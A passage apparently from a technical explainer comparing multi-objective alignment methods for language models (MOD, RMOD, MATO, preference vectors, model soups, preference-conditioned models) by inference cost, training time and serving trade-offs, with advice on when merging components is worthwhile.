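| Bone Soups | One model per objective | 1 | New runs for all components, if each is to include the objective |
| MOD | One model per objective | One per objective | One training run |
| Preference vectors | The starting model and one vector per objective | 1 | Two DPO runs |
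| RMOD | One model and a value function per objective | 16, plus the value functions | A reward model and a value function |
| MATO | One model | One per objective, plus two | A written description |
| Preference-conditioned model | One model | 1 | Retraining, or possibly a new prompt |

With two objectives, Luo and colleagues measured 0.12 seconds per token for MOD, 0.16 for MATO and 0.05 for Rewards-in-Context. With ten objectives, MATO took 0.56 seconds per token, or 0.15 when its passes ran in parallel. RMOD took about ten times as long as generating a single response. Son and colleagues avoided most of that extra time by fine-tuning a model on RMOD's responses. The new model's win rate was 57.9%, close to RMOD's 59.1%.

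Training can also take a long time. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, MOD's components took 131 hours to train, compared with 3.4 hours for Rewards-in-Context. Preference vectors took 4 hours and Rewarded Soups took 31 on the same hardware, because preference vectors use DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

Parameter averaging has another drawback in a service with many users. Each merged model fits only one set of preference weights, so users with different weights need different merged copies. A preference-conditioned model can serve them all with the same parameters. MOD can also serve many sets of weights at once, because its component models never change.

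Combining models makes most sense when the components already exist and share a starting model, or when developers expect to add objectives often. It also helps when a conditioned model doesn't respond to the weights in its prompt, because the combination coefficients change the parameters or probabilities directly. For a fixed set of conflicting objectives, one conditioned model is usually better, as MAESTRO's lead over both soup methods on BeaverTails suggests.

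A developer who already has the components can check whether merging or mixing them is worthwhile by training one more model on the equal mixture of preferences. The merged or mixed model has to come close to that model's weighted score at (0.5, 0.5) and beat the better of the two components there. If it doesn't beat that component, giving each user the component that scores highest for their preference weighting takes less compute and is at least as good for the equal mixture.
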